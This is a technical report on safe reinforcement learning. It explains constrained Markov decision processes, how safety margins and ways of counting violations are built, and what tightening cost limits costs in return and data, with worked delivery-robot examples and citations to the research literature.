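# The Performance Price of Conservative Safety Margins

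## Returns, cost limits and safety margins

In reinforcement learning and automatic control, a safety margin is the distance between the limit a system must respect and the stricter limit its designers impose. Designers add margins because a learning agent relies on estimates of how unsafe its behaviour will be, and some of those estimates are too low. A margin usually lowers the agent's reward, because it rules out some high-reward behaviour that was within the true limit. For example, if a warehouse robot must keep 10 centimetres away from people but its designers set 50 because its sensors are noisy, it will take longer routes and stay out of some aisles it could have used safely.

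### The constrained problem

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores progress on the task. It picks actions using a policy, which gives each action a probability in every state. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode (one run from start to finish), usually averaged over many episodes because both the policy and the environment involve chance.

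Safe reinforcement learning counts unsafe events or states with a cost signal, which is separate from the reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. The robots earn rewards for reaching goals, pressing buttons or pushing boxes. Each time step with an unsafe interaction, such as entering a hazard zone or touching a fragile vase, adds a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so a policy may do something unsafe in up to 25 steps per episode, on average.

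A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts the two signals together. A Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential choice, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit. Write R(π) for the expected return of policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost, and d for the cost limit. The problem is then:

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

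A policy that meets the limit is feasible. C(π) is an average over episodes, so a feasible policy can still exceed the limit in individual episodes.

In this report, "cost" always means the safety signal. Control engineers use the word for the quantity a controller tries to minimise, such as fuel or tracking error, which is roughly reward with its sign reversed.

Under the formula, a policy gains nothing by being safer than the limit d requires. Ray and colleagues consider this an advantage, since reducing cost beyond a certain point generally brings no useful gain in safety. But it also means that when more risk brings more return, the best policy is exactly at the limit, where any error in the cost estimate can put it over.

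PPO-Lagrangian is one of two algorithms that recur throughout the experimental literature. It trains the policy on a combined score, R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how much each update changes the policy. The multiplier λ sets how much each unit of cost lowers the score. The algorithm raises λ while the measured cost exceeds d and lowers it while the cost is below d.

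Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in a 2017 paper of the same name. CPO enforces the cost limit d at every update. Among policies close to the current one (the "trust region"), it picks the policy with the highest estimated return that keeps estimated cost within d. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO updates the policy solely to reduce cost.

### Why agents get margins

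An agent does not know C(π), so it relies on a noisy estimate from a limited number of episodes or a learned model of the environment. Optimisation favours actions whose costs are underestimated, so the errors do more harm than they would if they averaged out. For example, two actions might each have a true cost of 10, with estimates that are independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. If the agent picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate will be 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise. Its average is 9, which is below the true cost even though each action's estimate is unbiased.

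Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested whether CPO and a Lagrangian method underestimate costs. They compared each algorithm's cost estimates during training with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates were consistently too low across several environments. The error spreads because these algorithms base each state's estimate on those for the states that follow. An action with a high reward and an underestimated cost looks safe, the agent takes it, and the states leading up to it start to look safe too.

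A further source of error lies in the update step. CPO predicts the cost of a new policy from data that the old policy gathered, and the prediction gets worse as the two diverge. Achiam and colleagues prove a ceiling on the resulting overshoot:

C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor (how much weight future costs get), and ε measures how much the new policy's choices change expected future cost in the worst state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the overshoot could reach about 1,400 times ε, which is too much to subtract from a limit in practice. In the experiments, CPO came close to satisfying its constraint without any margin, so the worst case is a poor guide to how wide a margin needs to be. Designers therefore choose the width by a mix of statistics and trial and error.

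### Four ways to build a margin

The simplest margin is a lower cost limit. The designer picks a number m and trains the agent on

C(π) ≤ d − m.

With d = 25 and m = 5, the agent aims for 20. The margin can also change over time. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, start with a large margin, while the agent knows little, and shrink it as data accumulate. (They write their constraint as a floor that a safety score must exceed, so their margin raises the threshold; for a cost it lowers the limit.)

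A pessimistic cost estimate leaves the limit alone and inflates the figure that the agent compares with it:

estimated C(π) + k × (standard deviation of the estimate) ≤ d.

Suppose the cost limit d is 25 and k is 2. A policy with an estimated cost of 20 and a standard deviation of 1 passes, because 20 + 2 × 1 = 22. A policy with the same estimate and a standard deviation of 3 fails, because its total is 26. This is equivalent to lowering the limit by k standard deviations, so the margin is wider for unfamiliar behaviour than for behaviour the agent has tried often. Achiam and colleagues use a cruder version, which adds to each step's cost the probability, according to a learned model, of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. Gao and colleagues use another, which adds an extra cost in states that resemble ones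 where the agent has already come to harm, together with a correction that keeps the estimate from drifting too high.

In control engineering the usual form is constraint tightening, and its usual home is model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, observes where the system has ended up, and plans again. The constraint typically applies to states: stay in the lane, keep the temperature below a maximum. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, describe the common "tube" method. A secondary controller keeps the true state within a known distance of the planned one, whatever disturbance occurs within assumed bounds, and the planner keeps only those states that would remain permitted after any error of that size:

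planned state x is allowed only if x + e is permitted for every possible error e.

If a robot must stay within 1 metre of a corridor's centre line and may stray up to 0.3 metres from its plan, the plan must stay within 0.7 metres of the line. Brunke and colleagues note that guarding against the worst case this way usually performs poorly, because a cautious estimate of the disturbances requires a wide margin, which leaves the plan little room.

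A chance constraint is less strict because it only has to hold with at least a stated probability, say 95% at each time step, so the margin must cover most errors but not the rarest. If the robot's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, a 95% constraint needs a margin of about 0.16 metres, and the plan may go out to 0.84 metres.

The last form is a heavier penalty for cost. The agent maximises

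R(π) − λ C(π)

with a fixed λ larger than the designer would otherwise have chosen. The trouble is that nobody can read off in advance which λ produces which cost. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1 it ran up massive costs. With a coefficient of 5 it kept costs down and never learned to earn any reward.

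Lowering the limit, using a pessimistic estimate and tightening a state constraint all rule out policies or plans that would otherwise be permitted. A heavier penalty leaves every policy available but changes which one scores best.

In practice the algorithm can blur this distinction, because a Lagrangian method turns whatever limit it receives into a penalty. He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, encountered this when they tried to eliminate violations in Safety Gym by setting the cost limit below zero, which no policy can meet when costs are never negative. At a limit of −1.0, CPO reached zero violations but lost a large part of its return because it had stopped optimizing for reward, while PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero. Because the same nominal margin can affect algorithms so differently, comparisons between papers that report only the limit deserve some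 suspicion.

### The Slater gap

How much margin a task can bear depends on how safe its safest policy is. The Slater gap is the distance between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves:

Slater gap = d − (lowest possible C(π)).

If the limit is 25 and the most careful policy still has a cost of 5 per episode, the gap is 20. A margin of 10 leaves some room, but a margin of 21 makes the constraint infeasible, meaning that no policy satisfies it, even though many satisfy the true limit. If a robot can stand still at no cost, the gap equals the entire limit. If moving obstacles can hit the robot wherever it stands, the gap is smaller. With several constraints, theorists find a policy that stays strictly below every limit and use its smallest distance to any limit as the gap.

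Most proofs about learning in CMDPs assume that the gap is greater than zero, which is known as Slater's condition. The agent may not know the size of the gap at the start, so a designer who fixes m beforehand is guessing that m fits within it.

### Counting violations

"Violation" can mean a total cost above the limit or a single visit to a forbidden state, and a policy can easily do the second without the first. For example, a Safety Gym policy with exactly 20 unsafe steps in every episode never exceeds a cost limit of 25, even though 2% of its time steps are unsafe.

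The most common measure in experiments compares average cost with the limit. Ray and colleagues report the excess, max(0, C(π) − d), for the policy at the end of training. They also report the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps, so that harm during training counts as well. For a limit of 25 in 1,000 steps, the target rate is 0.025. They concede that a training run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one.

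Another approach is to report the share of episodes or time steps that violate the limit. Theoretical work more often adds up violations over all of learning, in one of two ways. The sum with cancellation adds C − d for every episode, so an episode below the limit offsets one above it. The sum without cancellation, known as "strong" or "positive" violation, adds only the amounts above the limit. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that an algorithm can score zero on the sum with cancellation while being unsafe in every second episode. They note that driving a vehicle too cautiously today does not make up for its hitting a wall yesterday.

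Four made-up episodes show how far the measures can differ. The cost limit is 25, and the episodes have costs of 10, 45, 5 and 40.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 100 / 4 | 25, exactly at the limit |
| Cost rate | 100 / 4,000 steps | 0.025, exactly on target |
| Share of episodes above the limit | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Sum with cancellation | −15 + 20 − 20 + 15 | 0 |
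| Sum without cancellation | 0 + 20 + 0 + 15 | 35 |

Müller and colleagues, like Zuo and colleagues, apply their sums to the expected cost of the policy in use, not to the costs of individual episodes. The strong violation in the last row is therefore 35 if the four figures are the expected costs of four successive policies. If they are instead the costs of four runs of one policy whose expected cost is 25, the strong violation is zero, even though half the runs exceed the limit. A guarantee of no strong violation thus covers a policy's average cost, not the cost of each run.

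Ruling out bad individual episodes requires a different constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, lists several, including a requirement that total cost stay within the limit with probability 1, and a joint chance constraint, which caps the probability of entering any unsafe state during an episode. That probability cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps per episode, so a designer who wants at most 5% of episodes to contain an unsafe state can limit the expected number to 0.05. This guarantees the 5% limit but can add a safety margin. If each unsafe episode contains ten unsafe steps, for example, at most one episode in 200 can be unsafe, which is ten times stricter than the designer intended.

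## How much return the best policy loses

When designers tighten the safety limit, even an agent that knows its environment exactly and always finds the best policy usually loses return. The margin alone causes this loss, since such an agent has no estimation error or unfinished training. An agent that has to learn its environment loses more return while it gathers data.

### The return–cost frontier

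Write F(b) for the highest expected return that any policy can achieve with an expected cost of at most b. Plotted against b, this is the return–cost frontier. If the true limit is d and the margin is m, then

price of the margin = F(d) − F(d − m).

Take a delivery robot with a cost limit of 25 and three policies. If it stays parked, its cost and return are both 0. On a slow route it has a cost of 10 and a return of 60, and on a fast route a cost of 40 and a return of 100. The fast route alone breaks the limit. But the robot can toss a fair coin before each episode and take the slow route on heads and the fast one on tails. Its expected cost is then 25 and its expected return 80, which is the best it can do. (Mixing the fast route with staying parked would earn only 62.5 at the same cost.)

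The frontier never falls as the cost limit rises, because every policy that meets a limit of 10 also meets a limit of 20. It is also concave, meaning that each unit increase in the limit adds no more return than the one before. This is because the robot can flip a biased coin to choose between two policies. Adjusting the bias lets it reach any point on the straight line between them, so the frontier cannot dip below a line that joins two of its points.

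Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove concavity for CMDPs with continuous states and actions. Their proof uses the occupation measure, which records how much of its time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Return and cost are both weighted sums over this measure, and the average of two occupation measures is always the occupation measure of some policy. A single policy that randomises during the episode can therefore match the expected return and cost of the coin toss. This can matter for safety, because a robot that tosses one coin per episode takes a route with an expected cost of 40 in half its episodes.

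The best policy needs very little randomness. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) found that the policy with the highest long-run average reward under one cost limit is either deterministic or a mixture of two deterministic policies, with a biased coin deciding between them at each step. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that in finite problems, moving between two neighbouring deterministic policies on the frontier requires randomising in at most one state.

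With finitely many states and actions, the frontier is a chain of straight segments with a deterministic policy at every corner. *Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications* (Luo, Li and Pappas, 2025) proves this for problems with two objectives and applies it to a sensor that decides when to transmit its readings. More transmissions improve the receiver's estimates, but at high transmission rates each additional one helps less. The robot's frontier has the same shape, with corners at costs of 0, 10 and 40.

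Concavity can fail if the agent cannot randomize between policies. Suppose the robot must pick one route and keep to it. At a limit of 25, it takes the slow route and gets a return of 60. Any margin up to 15 then leaves the return unchanged, and any wider margin reduces it to zero. *Multiplier Sensitivity in Isoperimetric Optimal Control* (2026) similarly cautions that in nonlinear control problems that fix the total of some quantity, the best achievable value need not be concave in that total or have a well-defined slope. Control engineers should therefore be careful with the results below, since an MPC controller normally plans a single sequence of actions and does not randomize. This is less of a concern for neural network policies, because Paternain and colleagues show that the departure from the ideal theory is small if the network can approximate any policy closely enough.

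### What each margin costs the robot

If the robot can mix its policies, tightening the limit of 25 has these effects:

| Margin | Limit imposed | Best mixture | Return | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1/2 slow, 1/2 fast | 80 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 2/3 slow, 1/3 fast | 73.3 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 10 | slow only | 60 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 1/2 parked, 1/2 slow | 30 | 50 |
| 25 | 0 | parked only | 0 | 80 |

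The first 5 units of margin reduce the return by 6.7, and going from 15 to 20 units reduces it by another 30. Until the limit falls to 10, the robot meets it by replacing fast trips with slow ones. Each replacement gives up 40 of return to save 30 of cost, or 1.33 of return per unit of cost. Below 10, there are no fast trips left, so the robot has to replace slow trips with staying parked. That gives up 60 of return to save 10 of cost, or 6 per unit.

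Concavity guarantees this pattern in every CMDP, though not the size of the jump. Each further unit of margin reduces the best policy's return by at least as much as the last, so doubling a margin at least doubles the loss. A designer who extrapolates from the small loss at a small margin will therefore tend to underestimate the loss at a large one.

### The multiplier as a price

Lagrangian methods such as PPO-Lagrangian train on the combined score R(π) − λ(C(π) − d). At the optimal multiplier, λ*, the highest possible score equals the best return within the limit:

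max over π of [R(π) − λ*(C(π) − d)] = F(d).

Paternain and colleagues derive this property, called strong duality, from concavity, assuming bounded rewards and Slater's condition. It takes two steps to get from strong duality to the return lost by adding a safety margin.

First, no policy can score more than F(d). Second, consider the best policy under the tighter limit d − m. Its return is F(d − m) and its cost is at most d − m, so its score is at least F(d − m) + λ*m. Putting the two together gives

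F(d) − F(d − m) ≥ λ*m.

A margin of m therefore lowers the best return by at least λ*m. The same argument shows that loosening the limit by m raises the best return by at most λ*m. Where the frontier has a single slope, the two bounds imply, as m shrinks, that this slope equals λ*. Economists call the multiplier a shadow price because it is the rate at which the best return changes as the limit moves.

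Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel give the argument for optimisation problems in general in *Convex Optimization*. *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) has a version for CMDPs with several constraints, where the minimum loss of return is the sum of each margin times its own multiplier.

For the robot at a limit of 25, λ* is 1.33. At that value, the slow route's return minus λ* times its cost is 60 − 13.3 = 46.7, and the fast route's is 100 − 53.3 = 46.7. Because the two tie, the limit determines how the best policy mixes them. A margin of 5 reduces the best return by exactly 5 × 1.33 = 6.7. For a margin of 20, the same calculation gives 26.7, but the actual loss is 50 because the frontier gets steeper as the limit falls.

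A converged Lagrangian method therefore estimates how much a slightly larger margin would reduce return. *CLAUSE* (2025) uses multipliers this way in a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). The system has separate budgets for graph edges, interaction steps and tokens, and each multiplier measures how much accuracy one more unit of its budget would add.

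The estimate is least useful at a corner. At a limit of exactly 10, every multiplier between 1.33 and 6 is optimal for the robot. Loosening the limit slightly raises the best return by 1.33 per unit, while tightening it slightly lowers the best return by 6 per unit. If training settled on a multiplier of 2, a designer who used it to predict the return lost by adding margin would underestimate the loss by a factor of three.

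There is a ceiling to go with the floor. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, show that the price of a margin is at most m times the optimal multiplier at the tighter limit. So

m × (multiplier at d) ≤ price ≤ m × (multiplier at d − m).

The ceiling is the more practical bound, because a designer who uses a margin trains the agent at the tighter limit anyway. Suppose the robot trains at a limit of 20 and its multiplier settles at 1.33. The margin of 5 then reduces return by at most 6.7, and the designer can work this out without training a second agent at 25. At a limit of 5, the margin is 20 and the multiplier is 6, so the ceiling is 20 × 6 = 120. The actual loss is 50, which shows that the ceiling is loose when a margin crosses a corner.

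Corners also make fixed penalties hard to tune. If the robot maximises R(π) − λC(π), it takes the fast route for any λ below 1.33, the slow route for any λ between 1.33 and 6, and stays parked for any λ above 6, so raising λ from 2 to 5 changes nothing, but raising it from 5 to 7 stops the robot. A similar effect may explain the trouble Achiam and colleagues had with fixed penalties on their four-legged robot, though training difficulties could produce the same pattern.

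### A bound from mixing in a safe policy

Both multiplier bounds require solving a constrained problem. Another upper bound on the lost return requires only the best policy's return, plus the return and cost of one policy whose cost is strictly below the limit.

Let π* be the best policy at limit d, and let π₀ be a policy with cost d − G, where G is greater than zero. If π₀ is the safest policy available, G is the Slater gap. Now mix the two, giving π₀ a weight of m/G and π* the rest. Since π* costs at most d, the mixture's cost is at most

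(1 − m/G) × d + (m/G) × (d − G) = d − m.

The mixture therefore meets the tighter limit. The best policy at that limit must do at least as well as the mixture, so

price ≤ (m/G) × (R(π*) − R(π₀)).

The margin has to fit within G, since the weight on π₀ cannot exceed 1.

For the robot, take staying parked as the safe policy. Then G is 25 and the difference in returns is 80, so the bound is 3.2 per unit of margin:

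| Margin | Floor: λ* × m | True price | Ceiling: mixing with parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 16 |
| 15 | 20 | 20 | 48 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 50 | 64 |
| 25 | 33.3 | 80 | 80 |

The ceiling holds for every margin, but for the smaller margins it is more than twice the actual loss, because the robot can switch from the fast route to the slow one instead of parking. The derivation doesn't require π₀ to be the safest policy. With the slow route as π₀, G is 15 and the difference in returns is 20, so the ceiling is 1.33 per unit of margin, which equals the actual loss per unit for any margin up to 15. A designer who wants a useful ceiling should therefore choose a π₀ that is safe and also performs well, and use the safest policy only if no other policy meets the margin.

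Zuo and colleagues use this step to bound how much return their algorithm loses in each episode because of its shrinking margin. Their mixture has the same weights, but their bound has an extra term because the algorithm also rewards randomness in the policy, which moves the policy slightly away from the constrained optimum. They then replace the difference in returns with its largest possible value, which is the number of steps in an episode because no step earns more than 1.

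Singh and colleagues give a cruder bound, in which the multiplier at the tighter limit is at most the full range of rewards divided by the gap that remains after tightening. If the robot's returns can range from 0 to 100 and a margin of 5 leaves a gap of 20, the loss is at most 5 × 100/20 = 25. Mixing with the parked policy gives a bound of 16, and the actual loss is 6.7. Worst-case formulas like this are useful in proofs because they don't require knowing the frontier's shape, but they make poor forecasts for a particular task.

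The formula allows a large loss when the margin is a large share of the gap between the limit and the safest policy's cost. If the limit is 25 and the safest policy has a cost of 0, a margin of 4 can reduce the return by at most 16% of the difference between the best policy's return and the safest policy's. If the safest policy has a cost of 20, the same margin can reduce the return by up to 80% of that difference.

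### When a margin is free

A margin does not reduce return if the agent would have stayed within the tighter limit anyway. Suppose the robot's limit is 60 instead of 25. The fast route has the highest return and a cost of 40, so the limit does not bind, meaning that removing it would not change the best return. Any margin up to 20 loses no return. In general, the largest margin that loses no return is the limit minus the cost of the best unconstrained policy, or of the lowest-cost one if several tie.

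The optimal multiplier here is zero because, as Boyd and colleagues explain, a constraint with room to spare always has a multiplier of zero. But this only means that the first part of a margin doesn't reduce return. At a limit of 60, a margin of 35 brings the robot back to a limit of 25 and reduces its return by 20.

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to look for such cases in recorded data before training. The test compares the highest return among episodes within the limit with the highest return among episodes at or above it. If the first is clearly higher, the best policy probably lies inside the limit. On datasets like this, standard algorithms that ignored the limit still learned safe policies with high returns. They did worse as the advantage of the safe episodes shrank. The test can mislead in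 very random environments, where a lucky start can give an episode within the limit a high return that no policy could safely repeat on average.

### Why prices do not carry over between tasks

The return lost to a margin depends on the shape of the frontier between d − m and d, which can differ widely between tasks. For example, suppose the parked robot stays at (0, 0), the fast route at (40, 100) and the limit at 25, and only the slow route changes. With the original slow route, a margin of 15 loses 20, a quarter of the return. If the slow route earned 95 instead of 60, the same margin would lose 2.5, or about 3%. With no slow route at all, it would lose 37.5, or 60%. All three tasks have the same limit, safest policy and best unconstrained policy, so a designer could not have predicted the loss from those alone.

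The amount of lost return also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the loss by ten without changing the best policy. Dividing the loss by the original return removes this effect, but the resulting percentage still depends on where zero return is set, which is often arbitrary. Liu and colleagues warn that their measure, also a difference between returns, supports comparisons only within a single task.

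Even within one task, some constraints can reduce return much more than others. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) splits the cost signal in CarGoal2, where a simulated car drives to goals among hazards and vases, and sets separate limits on entering hazards, touching vases and setting vases in motion. When the experimenters relaxed only the hazard limit, hazard cost rose from 2.66 to 5.89. When they relaxed only the vase-motion limit, vase-motion cost rose from 1.67 to 5.16. Relaxing the limit on touching vases barely changed how often the car touched them, because contact was already rare. A modest margin on vase contact would probably reduce return very little, while the same margin on hazards might reduce it more.

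The same experiment shows why it is hard to estimate the frontier from trained agents. With three limits relaxed together, the agent with separate limits earned a return of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. An agent with a single limit on total cost earned 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. The second agent had a lower return and a higher cost, so it was below the frontier, and its return understates what the best policy could earn at that cost.

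### The price of robustness

Operations researchers study a closely related quantity. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) consider linear programs, in which a planner maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Some of the weights are uncertain. For each constraint, the planner picks a number Γ, and the solution must satisfy the constraint even if any Γ of its uncertain weights take their worst values at once. The price of robustness is how much this protection lowers the planner's objective.

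Guarding against errors in every weight at once loses the most return and is rarely necessary. If a constraint has n uncertain weights with independent, symmetric errors, guarding against errors in any Γ of them limits the probability of violating the constraint to at most exp(−Γ²/2n). With 100 uncertain weights, guarding against errors in any 30 limits that probability to about 1%.

Bertsimas and Sim's measure differs from the return lost to a safety margin mainly in its baseline, which is a solution that treats the estimates as exact. When a constraint binds, this unprotected solution has no slack to absorb errors, and with symmetric errors it can violate the true constraint about half the time. Some of the value lost to protection was therefore available only by breaking the constraint. F(d) − F(d − m) excludes that part, because F(d) is the return of a policy that meets the true limit.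 Similarly, if an agent in an experiment was over the limit without a margin, the drop in return after adding one overstates the loss due to the margin.

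## What it costs to learn without violations

With a margin m, an agent that already knows its environment loses F(d) − F(d − m) in return. An agent that is still learning also needs a margin to cover its own errors, and it can narrow that margin only by collecting data. Forbidding violations therefore also requires extra data, reduces return while the agent collects data, or does both.

Sample complexity is the amount of data an algorithm needs before it can produce a policy whose return is within a chosen error ε of the best. It concerns only the final policy. Regret adds up the shortfall over all of learning:

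regret after K episodes = sum over k = 1, …, K of [F(d) − R(πₖ)],

where πₖ is the policy in use in episode k. If regret grows in proportion to √K, the average shortfall per episode falls as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. An agent that breaks the limit can earn more than F(d), which reduces its regret, so a regret figure means little without the violation figure beside it.

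### A small violation or none

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) compares two standards for the final policy. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's return must be within ε of the best, and its cost may exceed the limit by up to ε. Strict feasibility has the same return requirement but does not allow the cost to exceed the limit. The learner can choose any state and action and get a random next state from a simulator, so it can learn without harming anyone.

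With S states, A actions, discount factor γ and Slater gap G, the number of samples needed is, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ G² ε²)

The relaxed figure is the same as for an unconstrained problem, and the strict figure is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)G)². Each step's cost is at most 1, so the largest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − γ). The factor is the square of the ratio of this total to the Slater gap G, so halving the gap quadruples the data needed in the strict case.

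The factor comes from the margin. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and then solves the estimated problem with a shifted limit. Under relaxed feasibility it can loosen the limit slightly, because the permitted violation absorbs the estimation error. Under strict feasibility it must tighten the limit by at least the error in the cost estimate, or the policy could break the true limit. But the multiplier can be as large as about 1/((1 − γ)G), so a margin wider than roughly ε(1 − γ)G could reduce the return by more than ε. The learner therefore has to estimate cost to within about ε(1 − γ)G instead of ε. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so an estimate five times as accurate takes 25 times as much data.

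When the gap between the limit and the safest policy's cost is small, a small error in estimating cost can lose a lot of return. Suppose the limit is 25, the best policy has a cost of 25 and a return of 100, and the only alternative has a cost of 24 and a return of 0. A learner that overestimates the best policy's cost by 0.5 has to use the alternative a third of the time to stay within the limit, which loses 33 of return. If the alternative had a cost of 5, the same error would lose only 2.4.

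Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor in the worst case. They construct a family of CMDPs that differ only in one transition probability. A learner that cannot tell them apart will, in some of them, either break the limit or lose more than ε of return. Telling them apart takes as many samples as the strict formula gives. Easier tasks can need fewer samples. For example, if every policy meets the limit, the constraint adds no difficulty.

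The algorithm takes the Slater gap as an input, but the learner can estimate it to within a factor of two from additional samples. A designer with a simulator therefore does not have to guess whether the margin fits.

### Learning from episodes

Most agents cannot sample whatever state they like. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies a learner that has to run whole episodes of H steps. The learner needs about SAH³/ε² episodes under relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²G²) under strict feasibility, which is (H/G)² times as many. The earlier lower bound still applies, because a simulator can always imitate episodes, so learning from episodes cannot be easier than learning from a simulator.

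For an episode of 1,000 steps, the factor grows quickly as the gap shrinks:

| Slater gap | H/G | Extra data for strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 times |
| 50 | 20 | 400 times |
| 25 | 40 | 1,600 times |
| 12.5 | 80 | 6,400 times |

Safety Gym's cost limit is 25 per 1,000 steps, so its Slater gap is at most 25. The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, and Safety Gym's are continuous, so 1,600 is not a forecast for it. But because the gap can never be larger than the limit, a strict limit on rare events is a hard case for the theory even when a perfectly safe policy exists.

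A designer can avoid the extra data by accepting a lower return. The learner uses the relaxed algorithm but aims for a limit of d − ε, so the final policy may exceed that limit by ε and still stay within d. By the mixing bound, this margin lowers the return by at most εH/G, in addition to the error of ε that the algorithm already allows. With H/G = 40, the choice is between using 1,600 times the data and accepting a guaranteed bound on the error in the return that is about 41 times as large.

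Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, find the same pattern in tasks that never reset, where return and cost are long-run averages per step. Requiring strict feasibility multiplies the data needed by 1/G², with G now measured per step. For a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, or 0.025 per step, the factor is again 1/0.025² = 1,600. Their lower bounds show that this factor is unavoidable here too, although one of the bounds applies only to algorithms that sample every state and action equally often.

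None of these results keeps the agent within the limit while it learns. In Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm, the final policy picks at random among the policies used in training. Its expected cost is within the limit, but some of those policies may exceed it. This is acceptable for training in simulation, but not for a robot that learns among people.

### Staying within the limit throughout

To avoid violations from the first episode, the agent needs to know something safe to do at the start. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give it a policy whose expected cost is known to be below the limit. Their algorithm OptPess-LP then works as follows:

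1. It estimates rewards, costs and transitions from past episodes.
2. It raises each cost estimate and each reward estimate by an amount that shrinks as the agent gains experience with that action.
3. It uses the known safe policy until the raised estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit.
4. After that, it considers every policy whose raised cost estimate is within the limit and uses the one with the highest raised reward estimate.

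The raised costs are a pessimistic estimate and so act as a safety margin. The raised rewards give the agent a reason to try those actions anyway. A robot whose safe policy is to stay parked learns nothing about the aisles while parked. But once it is confident about the cost of parking, it can set out occasionally, and what it learns on each trip makes the next one easier to justify.

With high probability, every policy OptPess-LP uses has an expected cost within the limit. Its regret still grows only as √K. After n tries of an action, the uncertainty about it is proportional to 1/√n, and the sum 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K is about 2√K. The full bound is proportional to

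(H³/G) × √(S³AK),

where G is now the distance between the limit and the known safe policy's cost. Halving G doubles this bound. Forbidding violations thus leaves the growth rate of regret unchanged and makes its constant larger, though over a realistic number of episodes the constant may matter more than the rate.

Part of that constant comes from loose estimates that safety does not require. *DOPE* (2021) removes a factor of √S from the regret bound with an algorithm that uses narrower cost margins and is also optimistic about the transitions. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) removes a further √H with an algorithm called DOPE+. Earlier proofs assumed that an error in the transition estimates could add as much cost as a whole episode. DOPE+ instead uses the variance of future costs, which is usually much smaller, so a smaller margin gives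 the same confidence. In a test on a three-state problem with 30 steps per episode, both algorithms ran for 200,000 episodes without a violation, and DOPE+ had lower regret. The wider margin was over-conservative in this test because it reduced return without preventing any violations.

Even DOPE+ begins by repeating the safe policy for a number of episodes proportional to H³S²A/G². With 20 states (S), 5 actions (A), 5 steps per episode (H) and a gap (G) of 2.5, that comes to 40,000 episodes before constants and logarithmic factors. During these episodes, the agent earns only the safe policy's return.

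"Zero violation" again applies to expected cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) mixes a known safe policy with an exploratory one, whose weight is small enough to keep expected cost within the limit even if exploration has the highest possible cost. If the limit is 25, the safe policy has zero cost and the worst possible episode has a cost of 1,000, the exploratory policy can start with a weight of 2.5%. If a random draw before each episode decides which policy to use, the agent has zero violation by this definition, but one episode in 40 could have a cost of 1,000.

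### Bounded violations

Liu, Zhou and colleagues offer a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for when the designer doesn't know a safe policy but knows that some policy achieves a certain cost below the limit. It adjusts a multiplier, as PPO-Lagrangian does, and tightens the limit to d − mₖ in episode k, where the margin mₖ shrinks roughly as 1/√k. Early on, the margin may exceed the Slater gap, and the algorithm can break the limit.

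Regret again grows as √K, and total violation stays below a constant however long the agent runs. But in this total, episodes that satisfy the constraint with room to spare offset those that violate it. The errors and the margins each add up to roughly √K, and the proof subtracts the total margin from the total error.

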